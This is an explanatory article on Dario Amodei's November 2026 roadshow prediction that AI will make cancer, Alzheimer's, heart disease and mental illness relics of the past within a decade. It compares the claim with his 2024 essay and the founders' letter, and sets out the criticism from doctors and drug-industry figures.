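# Dario Amodei's November 2026 prediction that AI will make cancer and Alzheimer's disease "relics of the past" within a decade

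## What did Amodei tell investors?

On 10 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told prospective investors in a recorded video that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and the video was part of its sales presentation. Two days later *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a former German health minister and some doctors had called the timetable impossible.

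Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before he left in 2021 to start Anthropic, according to Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. Promises about medicine fit that purpose, though they may also affect the share price.

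In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells its shares to the public for the first time. The Holbrook Report's *Understanding IPOs* describes the usual process. An American company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which reviews it. The company then files an amended version with a proposed price range, and its managers give a series of presentations to investors, called a roadshow. Meanwhile, the banks running the sale collect orders to gauge demand, and they and the company set the price the night before trading starts. Anthropic filed on 26 October. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the start of the roadshow and an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as Singh (2026) reported in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His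 Father*.

### The video

The video lasts about 42 minutes, and Anthropic published it on its offering website in 11 chapters. It opens with an introduction, then covers the company's opportunity, products, research, approach to compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), strategy for selling to businesses and financial model, and ends with a conclusion. Three customers also have their own chapters: the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. Amodei is the main speaker, and his co-founder Tom Brown explains the chips, according to a Chinese account by 杨 (2026), *传Anthropic获6倍认购 IPO路演视频流出*.

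Most of this is about business. 杨 summarized the pitch as a flywheel in which better models bring in customers and make the computing budget go further, the revenue pays for more chips and research, and the models improve again. The remark about disease is one 29-word sentence. Press accounts quote it without a timestamp, so it is unclear which chapter it comes from. 杨 put it at the end of his summary, next to safety and the company's mission, as part of a long-term vision. That would fit the concluding chapter, but the remark could just as easily come from the introduction or the research chapter.

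Anthropic released the video on 10 November 2026. A brief from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经, *Anthropic发布IPO路演视频* (2026), reported at 22:52 that day that the video was on Anthropic's website, and a clip was circulating by the end of the day. Some reports date the release a day late. *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, gives 11 November, as does 杨, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), published on 12 November, says Anthropic released it "yesterday". Counted from the release date, "less than a decade" means before 10 November 2036.

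### The wording

Amodei told investors that "things like" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." The two fullest transcriptions, by Constantin and TechSpot, agree word for word on this sentence.

Other versions of the quotation differ slightly. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), a blog post written from the clip, leaves out the first few words without changing the substance. The Korean translation in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026) differs more, omitting "I think" and changing "less than a decade" to "within ten years".

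The sentence is loosely worded. "Things like" makes the list a set of examples, so Amodei may have had other diseases in mind too. Of the four he named, only Alzheimer's is close to being a single disease. Cancer is a family of well over a hundred diseases, with different causes and very different outlooks. Heart disease includes blocked arteries, failing heart muscle and disturbed rhythms, and mental illness includes conditions as different as depression, schizophrenia and anorexia. A more careful speaker might have said "most cancers" or "the most common forms of heart disease", but Amodei put no such limit on any of the four.

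Amodei said "will be" rather than "could be" or "might be". His only hedge, "I think", comes directly before "less than a decade", so the most natural reading is that he was sure of the outcome but unsure of the date. The placement is weak evidence, though, because people say "I think" out of habit, and the same sentence opens with "You know". He gave no probability, so a listener cannot tell whether he meant 55% or 95%.

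Amodei did not define "relics of the past". In ordinary speech, the phrase describes diseases that people hardly ever get or die of any more, such as smallpox everywhere and diphtheria in rich countries. That would be very hard to achieve for heart disease and cancer, the two leading causes of death in the United States.

Amodei did state a condition nearby, in a separate sentence. "I think if we do this right," he said, "we can create an age of miracles", in which humanity could solve problems that had defeated it for thousands of years. This is softer than his prediction because he used "can" instead of "will" and made the outcome conditional. He did not specify whether "we" meant Anthropic, the AI industry or people in general, or what doing it right would involve. 凤凰网 took him to mean the proper use of AI, which seems fair.

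The published accounts do not make clear whether the condition also applies to the forecast about the four diseases, and they differ even on the order of the sentences. Constantin and TechSpot both say Amodei added the "age of miracles" after the diseases, while Reece's transcription goes straight from the diseases to a remark about risk. Amodei probably does believe that the medical benefits depend on society handling AI well, because he and his co-founders had written as much two weeks earlier, but he stated the forecast itself without qualification. In the video he counted the ten years from the present, whereas EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the timeline in his October 2024 essay depended on the emergence of "powerful AI", his term for systems that surpass leading human experts in most fields and can work alone for long periods,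 in many copies at once.

Amodei said he believed that "the company which gets the risks right" would also be the one with "the license to operate that society trusts". In business, a licence to operate is the public's willingness to let a company carry on. He argues that AI can bring enormous benefits, but that people will let only a trusted company build them and will trust the company that handles the dangers well, so caution is a commercial advantage. His medical prediction helps make this case to investors by showing how large the benefits might be. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes passages of the registration statement that name dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, economic disruption and surveillance by authoritarian governments.

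Later that week, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that Anthropic was "very paranoid" about AI safety. They spoke at an investor event that the bank hosted as one of the sale's lead underwriters (Digital Journal, *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, 2026).

### The founders' letter

Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, had already described AI's medical potential in a letter to investors. The letter first appeared with the registration statement in October, and Turner quoted its main passage on medicine the next day. The founders wrote that they believed AI would "profoundly accelerate" medical and biological research, "potentially curing" diseases that people have suffered from for thousands of years. In another passage, which Anthropic displays at the top of its offering website, they wrote that AI, "if managed well", could "bring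 cures for major diseases within reach".

The claims in these sentences are much weaker than those in the video. The founders said that research "will" accelerate, but they described cures only as "potential". A cure "within reach" may still be years away from any patient. They also put the condition and the promise in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes only the promise has to cut the "if". Neither passage gives a date. The ten-year limit, which drew most of the criticism, came from Amodei's spoken version.

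The lists of diseases also differ. Both include cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, but the founders also listed rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, which Amodei replaced with mental illness in the video. That change made the forecast harder to fulfill. Many rare genetic diseases come from a fault in one known gene, and people have beaten infectious diseases before with vaccines and antibiotics, but researchers know of no single cause for most mental illness and have no precedent for making it disappear.

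The founders' achievements so far were modest by comparison. They wrote that Anthropic works with drug companies on tasks from drug discovery to clinical trials, and can cut the time needed to write a trial report "from months to minutes", a passage that Constantin highlighted. Turner quoted another passage, about biological discoveries that the company has begun to make with Claude. Its example is a "molecular machine" that might one day become a tool for gene editing. That tool may prove useful, as faster trial reports already are, but neither is a treatment.

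Lawyers review a securities filing line by line, so some difference in tone from a spoken pitch is to be expected. The letter is the better guide to what Anthropic has committed itself to as a company. Only the sentence in the video has a deadline, so it is the one that events can prove wrong.

### From "relics" to "cured"

Amodei did not use the word "cure" in his sentence about the four diseases, but others soon did. The remark first spread as a clip, and TechSpot's article includes a 10 November post on X by @ns123abc. Judging by Reece's transcription, the clip did not include the words "if we do this right". The news articles that followed used various verbs. Constantin's piece has "cure" in its title and "end cancer" in its headline. TechSpot wrote that Amodei promised AI would "eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's, then reported experts' view that no complete cure could arrive in ten years.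 Shrivastav's article is headlined *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, and the summary beneath uses "help eliminate".

Some reports weakened the claim. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) used the word "cure" but qualified it with "could" and "help", turning a flat forecast into a possibility that hardly anyone would dispute. 凤凰网 kept close to the original image by saying the diseases "may" become "history". EconoTimes weakened it most, using "less intractable" in the headline and saying in the text that the diseases would no longer be major unsolved challenges for medicine. 박 was one of the few to keep "relics of the past" in the headline.

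Making a disease a relic of the past, as Amodei predicted, is different from curing it, and either can happen without the other. Antibiotics have cured most cases of tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, many of whom never get the right drugs in time. Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, when doctors had no cure for it. A critic who objects that nobody will cure cancer by 2036 is therefore answering a slightly different claim from Amodei's, which prevention could in principle satisfy. In practice, making a disease a relic is usually harder than finding a cure, because the cure or vaccine must also reach nearly everyone who needs it.

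Still, the journalists had a basis for the word. The founders had written of "potentially curing" three of the four diseases, all but mental illness, in a letter on the same website as the video.

### Some medical terms

A drug candidate is a molecule or other treatment that researchers have chosen to test but no regulator has approved. Researchers test it in cells and animals, then in three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 trials, usually in a few dozen volunteers, check safety and dose. Phase 2 trials, in perhaps a few hundred patients, look for first signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials, in hundreds or thousands of patients, compare the candidate with a placebo or an existing treatment to test whether it works. If a regulator approves the candidate based on that evidence, the maker can sell it.

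The outcomes patients care about, such as living longer or keeping their memory, can take years to show. Researchers therefore sometimes measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour size or the level of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. This saves time, but a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient much.

Three figures describe how common and how deadly a disease is. Incidence is the number of new cases in a period, prevalence is the number of people living with the disease at a given time, and the mortality rate is the number of deaths from it per 100,000 people per year. They can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fatal disease and each survives for five years. Incidence is 100 a year and prevalence settles at about 500. If a new drug doubles survival to ten years, incidence stays the same but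 prevalence climbs towards 1,000. Mortality rates also rise as a population ages, even when medicine is improving, so statisticians age-standardise them by calculating what they would be if the populations being compared had the same mix of ages.

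## What had he predicted before, and what is his argument?

Amodei made a longer and more careful version of the same forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his website in October 2024. The essay describes what AI might do for the world "if everything goes right". It also covers poverty, government and work, but most of the reasoning behind the medical claim is in the parts on biology and neuroscience.

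Amodei knew something about both fields, having measured proteins with mass spectrometry and built probes for studying small groups of neurons earlier in his career. He also has a personal reason to care about the speed of medical research. Fortune (2025) reported that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% only three or four years later.

### What counts as powerful AI

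The medical forecast in the essay depends on powerful AI arriving first. Amodei prefers that term to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he thinks has attracted too much hype. By his definition, a powerful AI model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do any computer work that a remote worker can, and do it better than the most capable people in the world. It independently completes tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its makers can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either alone or with other copies. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

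A model that beat most professionals at most tasks would still fall short of this standard, as would one that outdid every living mathematician but could not manage a long laboratory project. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. For the essay, he assumed it would come reasonably soon and asked what would happen next.

### The forecast for each disease

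His central claim is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Fifty years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10, would be ten times the normal pace. He then listed what this progress might bring, but warned that he hadn't used a rigorous method to make the list and that it would almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

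He predicted the "elimination of most cancer" and thought reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible". He thought cancer was probably the hardest disease on his list to eliminate completely, and that some rare, difficult kinds might persist. His main evidence was that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year for decades, which he took to mean human scientists were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century.

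The arithmetic only partly supports his argument. A death rate that falls by 2% a year is down by about 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and takes almost 150 years to fall by 95%. So a century of progress at the historical pace would leave more than twice as many deaths as he suggested, unless the new treatments were much better than the ones behind the past trend. To fall by 95% in ten years, the death rate would have to drop by about 26% every year.

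Researchers do not fully understand what causes Alzheimer's disease. Amodei expected better measuring tools to help them find out, and he then saw "a good chance" that relatively simple interventions could eventually prevent it. He warned that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse. This matters for his roadshow prediction, because even a perfect preventive drug would leave people who already have the disease ill.

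Amodei wrote very little about heart disease. He put it in a catch-all category with diabetes, obesity and autoimmune diseases, for which he forecast "improved treatment". He did not say that AI would eliminate heart disease, though he thought most diseases in this category were easier problems than cancer or Alzheimer's and pointed out that deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half.

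He was bolder about mental illness, though he admitted he was no expert in psychiatric disease. "Most mental illness can probably be cured", he wrote, giving post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, schizophrenia and addiction as examples. He expected progress from new drugs and genetics, tools that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, theories of the brain that borrow from AI research, and better behavioural therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. He thought conditions that come from the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, might be harder to treat.

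He guessed that scientists working without AI were on track to cure or prevent most mental illness in the next 100 years, and that AI might therefore do it in 5 to 10 years. At ten times the normal pace, 100 years of work takes ten years. By his own figures, mental illness therefore belongs at the slow end of the range, unless AI speeds up research by more than ten times, which he left open as a possibility.

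The list also included nearly all infectious disease, most genetic disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years, none of which Amodei mentioned in the roadshow sentence.

### When the clock starts

Amodei called his definition of powerful AI "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting", so the end date depends on when powerful AI arrives. The table shows this for three possible arrival dates.

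| Powerful AI arrives at the end of | End date if progress takes 5 years | End date if progress takes 10 years | Time left before 10 November 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2031 | 2036 | 9 years 10 months |
| 2027 | 2032 | 2037 | 8 years 10 months |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years 10 months |

If the work takes five years, powerful AI could arrive as late as November 2031 and the prediction could still come true. If it takes the full ten, powerful AI had to exist already when Anthropic released the video.

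Amodei himself said in October 2024 that, on "an aggressive AI timeline", the world might achieve everything on his list "7-12 years from now", which meant between late 2031 and late 2036. The roadshow deadline falls within weeks of the end of that period, so the date has hardly moved in two years. But in 2024 the date rested on an aggressive assumption about AI, and in November 2026 he presented it to investors as what he expected to happen.

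### The argument

Amodei did not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them are tools for measuring or changing living things.
2. What mainly limits the rate of these discoveries is a shortage of talented, creative researchers.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at the same time.
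4. Powerful AI would supply millions of such researchers, able to do the whole job of a biologist. The rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold.
5. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries, so it would speed up too.
6. The resulting treatments would work much better than most of today's, and would therefore get through clinical trials faster.
7. Medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived.

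His examples of the key discoveries include CRISPR, a method for editing genes; cheap genome sequencing; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. The importance of such tools is hard to dispute, but his figures are much less certain. Amodei wrote that there was "perhaps" one such discovery a year and that together they "arguably" drove more than half of progress, and he cited no study for either figure.

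The tenfold speed-up also depends heavily on the claim that everything else follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries accounted for half of all progress and came ten times as fast, while the other half continued at its current pace, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast. At that rate, 50 to 100 years' worth of progress would take between 9 and 18 years.

The claim about talent is the most important one, and Amodei gave three reasons for it. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have been made years earlier. Successful projects often begin as scrappy afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. These points are reasonable, but repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a scientist who has made one famous discovery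 also gets better students, better equipment and more freedom to try again.

CRISPR is his main example of a discovery that came late. He wrote that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for gene editing. In an early 2026 interview, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, he said the connection "could have been made 30 years ago".

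The history does not fit this very well. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeats in the DNA of a bacterium, and nobody knew what they were for. In 2005, once laboratories had sequenced many more viruses and bacteria, several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system gave bacteria immunity, and gene editing followed in 2012 and 2013. A brilliant reader of the scientific literature might have saved a few years near the end, but for most of the 25 years researchers lacked the data they needed.

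Amodei argued that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist", which would choose the questions, design the experiments, and run them through laboratory robots or by instructing people. He emphasized this to correct what he saw as a misunderstanding among biologists, who often object that AI can analyze data but cannot produce any, so bad data will give bad results. His best evidence that AI could transform the field was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold does only one task, and Amodei himself called this kind of success "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

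He accepted that clinical trials are slow, but blamed much of the delay on weak drugs. He wrote that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need very large trials to measure its effects. He argued that approval is easier when a drug works very well. He pointed to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thought that about two months would have been enough. He estimated that future drugs might take about a year from start to finish.

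The vaccines are a convenient example because infection was so common during the pandemic that researchers could soon see whether they worked. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease could be just as effective, but researchers could need years to establish that because the disease develops so slowly.

### The limits he named

Amodei anticipated several of these objections. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and listed what might limit it: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, problems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and experiments on people often take years. Good data are scarce because it is hard to isolate one process in the body from thousands of others. Bureaucracy and regulation add further delays once human trials begin. He gave developing a cure for cancer as an example of a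 project that may have an "irreducible minimum" length, however intelligent the researchers are.

If half the time in a research project is spent thinking and planning, and the other half waiting for cells, animals and patients, even instant thinking would only double the project's speed. A project could become ten times as fast without shorter waits only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of its original time.

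Amodei's two answers were to run a huge number of projects at once and to use AI to shorten the waiting, for instance with cell models or simulations good enough to replace some experiments on animals and people. Running projects in parallel would produce more discoveries each year. It would help much less with a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the result of the last, and the route to an Alzheimer's treatment may well be such a chain. Amodei conceded the general point, which is one reason he was "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year.

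Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, begins a paper on AI and research with Amodei's call to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when other things, such as data or time, are in short supply. Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field, which would be more informative than a single figure for all of biology.

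Fidji Simo, a co-founder of ChronicleBio, thinks that in many areas a lack of the right data is a bigger obstacle than regulation. According to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she is optimistic about cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic, imaging and clinical data. For complex chronic diseases, she said, much of that groundwork does not yet exist. If she is right, there is little reason to expect four very different groups of diseases to disappear on the same schedule.

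### From the essay to the roadshow

In a November 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI working with top scientists might make medical progress ten times as fast, and so help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026).

In January 2026 Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition of powerful AI and said it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He saw "a decent chance" of one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* left out much of this caution, describing a "strong belief" that it would arrive within a year or two. If powerful AI did arrive that soon, the 5 to 10 years in his 2024 essay would end between early 2032 and early 2038, and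 the last part of that range falls after the roadshow deadline.

On 15 August 2026, Amodei addressed the public's distrust of AI in a post on X. Critics had blamed his warnings for it, but he denied that his messaging had been disproportionately negative (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He described a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry (Fortune, 2026), which he said a cheerful marketing campaign would not fix. He thought the promise that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that struck most people as a deception, and that companies would have to cure cancer to win them over. He also admitted that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Willison, 2026).

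According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee responded to the post by pointing out that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. Transformer, a publication about AI, replied that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market.

In the same post, Amodei promised "some early glimmers in the coming months" from Anthropic's work in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a new life sciences laboratory and a possible new gene-editing mechanism that Claude had found. It links to the biology section of the 2024 essay. The same day, Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported Amodei's view that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. 凤凰网 also reports that he counted these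 years from the present, which would put the end date between 2031 and 2036. In these reports, his prediction no longer depends on powerful AI arriving first, but he still said that AI "could" help cure "most" diseases.

By November Amodei had dropped those qualifications too. He had earlier predicted that Alzheimer's disease would be prevented, and now he predicted that it would disappear. His prediction for heart disease changed the most, from better treatment to a disease of the past. EconoTimes drew a similar contrast between the single outcome in the video and the separate aims in the essay.

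The image of a vanished disease did come from the essay, though. Amodei wrote there that he hoped the children of his friends and colleagues would grow up to find that any mention of disease sounds the way "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague" sounds today. In the video, he turned this hope into a prediction that cancer and Alzheimer's would be relics within a decade.

Some of the hardening comes from compressing a long essay into one sentence. Only investors who had read the essay could supply the missing conditions. The August post is harder to reconcile with the video. Less than three months after calling the promise to cure cancer a cliché, Amodei made an even bigger promise to investors. 박 put the two statements side by side. They do not strictly contradict each other, since in August Amodei had said only that the promise fails to persuade people, not that it was false. He had also explained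 in 2024 that he usually avoided such talk because AI companies that praise their own technology "can come off like propagandists".

### Has powerful AI arrived?

If powerful AI already existed, it would hardly matter that Amodei had started counting from the present. There is a good case that it does exist in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a proof that Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, in which one of its internal models settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI released papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology. Amodei's definition of powerful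 AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI has clearly met that part of it.

AI is also very good at some well-defined scientific work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

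Results on ordinary professional work are much less impressive. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, so progress has been very fast, but Amodei's definition requires better work than the most capable people can do.

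Research also depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The test did not involve biology, but a virtual biologist would need the same kind of judgement to decide which experiments to run.

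The journalist Kelsey Piper offers a plausible explanation for this uneven record in The Argument: AI language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, but curing cancer involves many tasks whose results they cannot. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can make many attempts and learn from its mistakes. There is no similarly quick way to find out whether a molecule will slow dementia. The mathematical results are therefore weaker evidence about medicine than they might seem. Claude's enzyme discovery, which Anthropic says needed "only high-level direction from our scientists", is more relevant, but it is one early result from one laboratory.

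As of December 2026, powerful AI in Amodei's sense has probably not arrived. Some models surpass leading experts in parts of mathematics, but none has been shown to do so in most fields, and the evidence is thin in biology, the field that matters most to his medical argument. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so outside tests may understate what AI can do. Weaker AI could also speed up some research before powerful AI arrives. But the essay counts its ten years from that arrival, so they have probably not begun, and each year of delay leaves one year less for medical progress before the deadline in his November prediction.

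### What other AI leaders have said

Other technology leaders have made similar forecasts, as Shrivastav noted. The closest is from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. He told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might one day help to cure all disease, and that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". His forecast covers more diseases than Amodei's and points to a slightly earlier date, around 2035, but the "maybe" makes it much less firm. The two men also expect much of the progress to come from different kinds of AI. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have built specialized models of proteins and other molecules, while Amodei is relying mainly on a general model that can do everything a biologist does.

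When the comedian Russell Brand drew attention to Amodei's August remarks about curing cancer, Elon Musk replied on X that "AI will do it", according to Webull. Musk's reply gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

During a sabbatical in 2024, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, build Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA. OpenAI set out its own case for AI in medicine in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The paper begins with the victory over infectious disease, which caused about a third of all deaths in the United States in 1900. This is a fair precedent for the idea that medicine can defeat the leading causes of death of an era, but that victory took decades, and clean water and better housing contributed to it as well as drugs.

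René Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, has said that AI may help people overcome cancer within the lifetime of the present generation. This is a much weaker claim than Amodei's, because it covers one disease and could allow another half-century, though 凤凰网 presented it as agreement. All of these men also run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

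## How did doctors, drug companies and the press respond?

Nearly all the doctors, scientists and drug company executives the press quoted after the video came out rejected Amodei's timetable. They mainly objected that new treatments take years to test and that scientists still know too little about the body. Some also objected to treating cancer or mental illness as a single problem. Several of these critics agree with Amodei that AI will improve medicine.

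Most of the responses were posts on X of a sentence or two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, collected more than a dozen of them. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) called the medical claims "ludicrous". He had just published an essay on why he would not invest in Anthropic's share sale, and he picked posts that supported his view. The posts are good evidence of what the critics argued, but not of how many experts agree with them. Measuring that would require asking a random sample of oncologists, neurologists, cardiologists and psychiatrists, including those who never post on X, how probable they think the same claims are.

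Popularity on X is no better a guide. By the counts on Marcus's page, a one-line joke by the virologist Angela Rasmussen about the failed blood-testing company Theranos had 16,200 likes, while a reasoned answer from Dave Ricks, chairman and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, had 575.

### Two versions of the question

Critics responded to different versions of the claim. On the evening of 10 November, the account @ns123abc posted the clip with a caption that said the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The post had 2.45 million views by Marcus's count. The cardiologist Eric Topol quoted it about four and a half hours later and called "curing all these diseases" in ten years impossible.

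The next day the health journalist Meg Tirrell posted Amodei's "relics of the past" quote and asked, "What do you think, bio folks?" Ricks replied, as did several people who work on cancer drugs or invest in them. They were responding to Amodei's own words, so their replies are a slightly better test of what he said. But the objection about time applies almost equally to curing a disease and making it a relic, because researchers have to test preventive drugs too, often for longer.

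### Not enough time

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and epidemiologist who was Germany's health minister from 2021 to 2025, made the most widely circulated objection. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026), he wrote on X that using AI against cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness could bring benefits, but that curing them in ten years was impossible. He did not explain why he left out heart disease, the fourth item on Amodei's list.

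Lauterbach added that it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew nothing about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since Amodei worked in biology before AI and his 2024 essay discusses clinical trials at some length. He may instead know the usual objections and find them less convincing than Lauterbach does.

Lauterbach still takes AI's abilities seriously. Gaugele's interview with him for the newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, *Lauterbach*, quotes his warning that AI could "very soon" develop substances that terrorists could use. The two views are consistent, because a poison does not have to be shown to a regulator to be safe or tested for years in thousands of patients, as a drug does.

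Topol did not explain in his post why he thought the goal was impossible. Others pointed to how long drug development takes. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops targeted cancer treatments, wrote that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. Rod Wong, a physician and biotech investor, asked whether someone could send Amodei a Gantt chart, a bar chart showing which tasks in a project must wait for others. He listed mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the regulator among the steps that developers are not allowed to skip. Rich Law, another critic, estimated that clinical testing would take five to eight years.

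In December *MIT Technology Review* made a similar argument in an article about AI and the drug industry. It said human testing usually takes seven years and concluded that curing humanity's ills by Amodei's deadline was impossible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The seven-year figure does not settle the matter by itself, because a very good drug that entered human trials in 2028 could finish them before November 2036. But the prediction requires treatments for four large groups of diseases. Researchers would first have to discover most of these treatments, and all of them would then have to reach nearly everyone who needs them. The critics' conclusion is much more convincing with those extra steps included, but hardly any critics mentioned them in their posts on X.

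Amodei had also answered part of the objection two years earlier by arguing that very effective drugs would get through trials much faster. The people whose posts Marcus reproduced mostly took the length of trials as given. Wong came closest to engaging with Amodei's argument. He called himself "an AI bull" and expected timelines to become "a lot shorter", but thought the order of the steps would limit how short they could get.

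### Not enough knowledge

Ricks gave two reasons for doubt. "The map of biology is still largely a blank page", he wrote, and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". The long pole is business slang for the slowest part of a project, which sets the finish date. Randomized proof comes from trials that assign patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, so that a difference in results is likely to come from the treatment.

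Even if regulators approved every promising drug overnight, researchers would still need to know which process in the body to change. For Alzheimer's disease and most mental illness, they often don't know. A company can therefore run a fast, well-designed trial and learn only that it chose the wrong target.

Ricks speaks with some authority, since Lilly develops and sells drugs for several of the conditions on Amodei's list. He also has commercial interests, because Anthropic sells its models to drug companies and has begun looking for drugs itself, which makes it a possible competitor as well as a supplier. That is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't depend on his motives, and many scientists without a commercial interest would say the same about biology.

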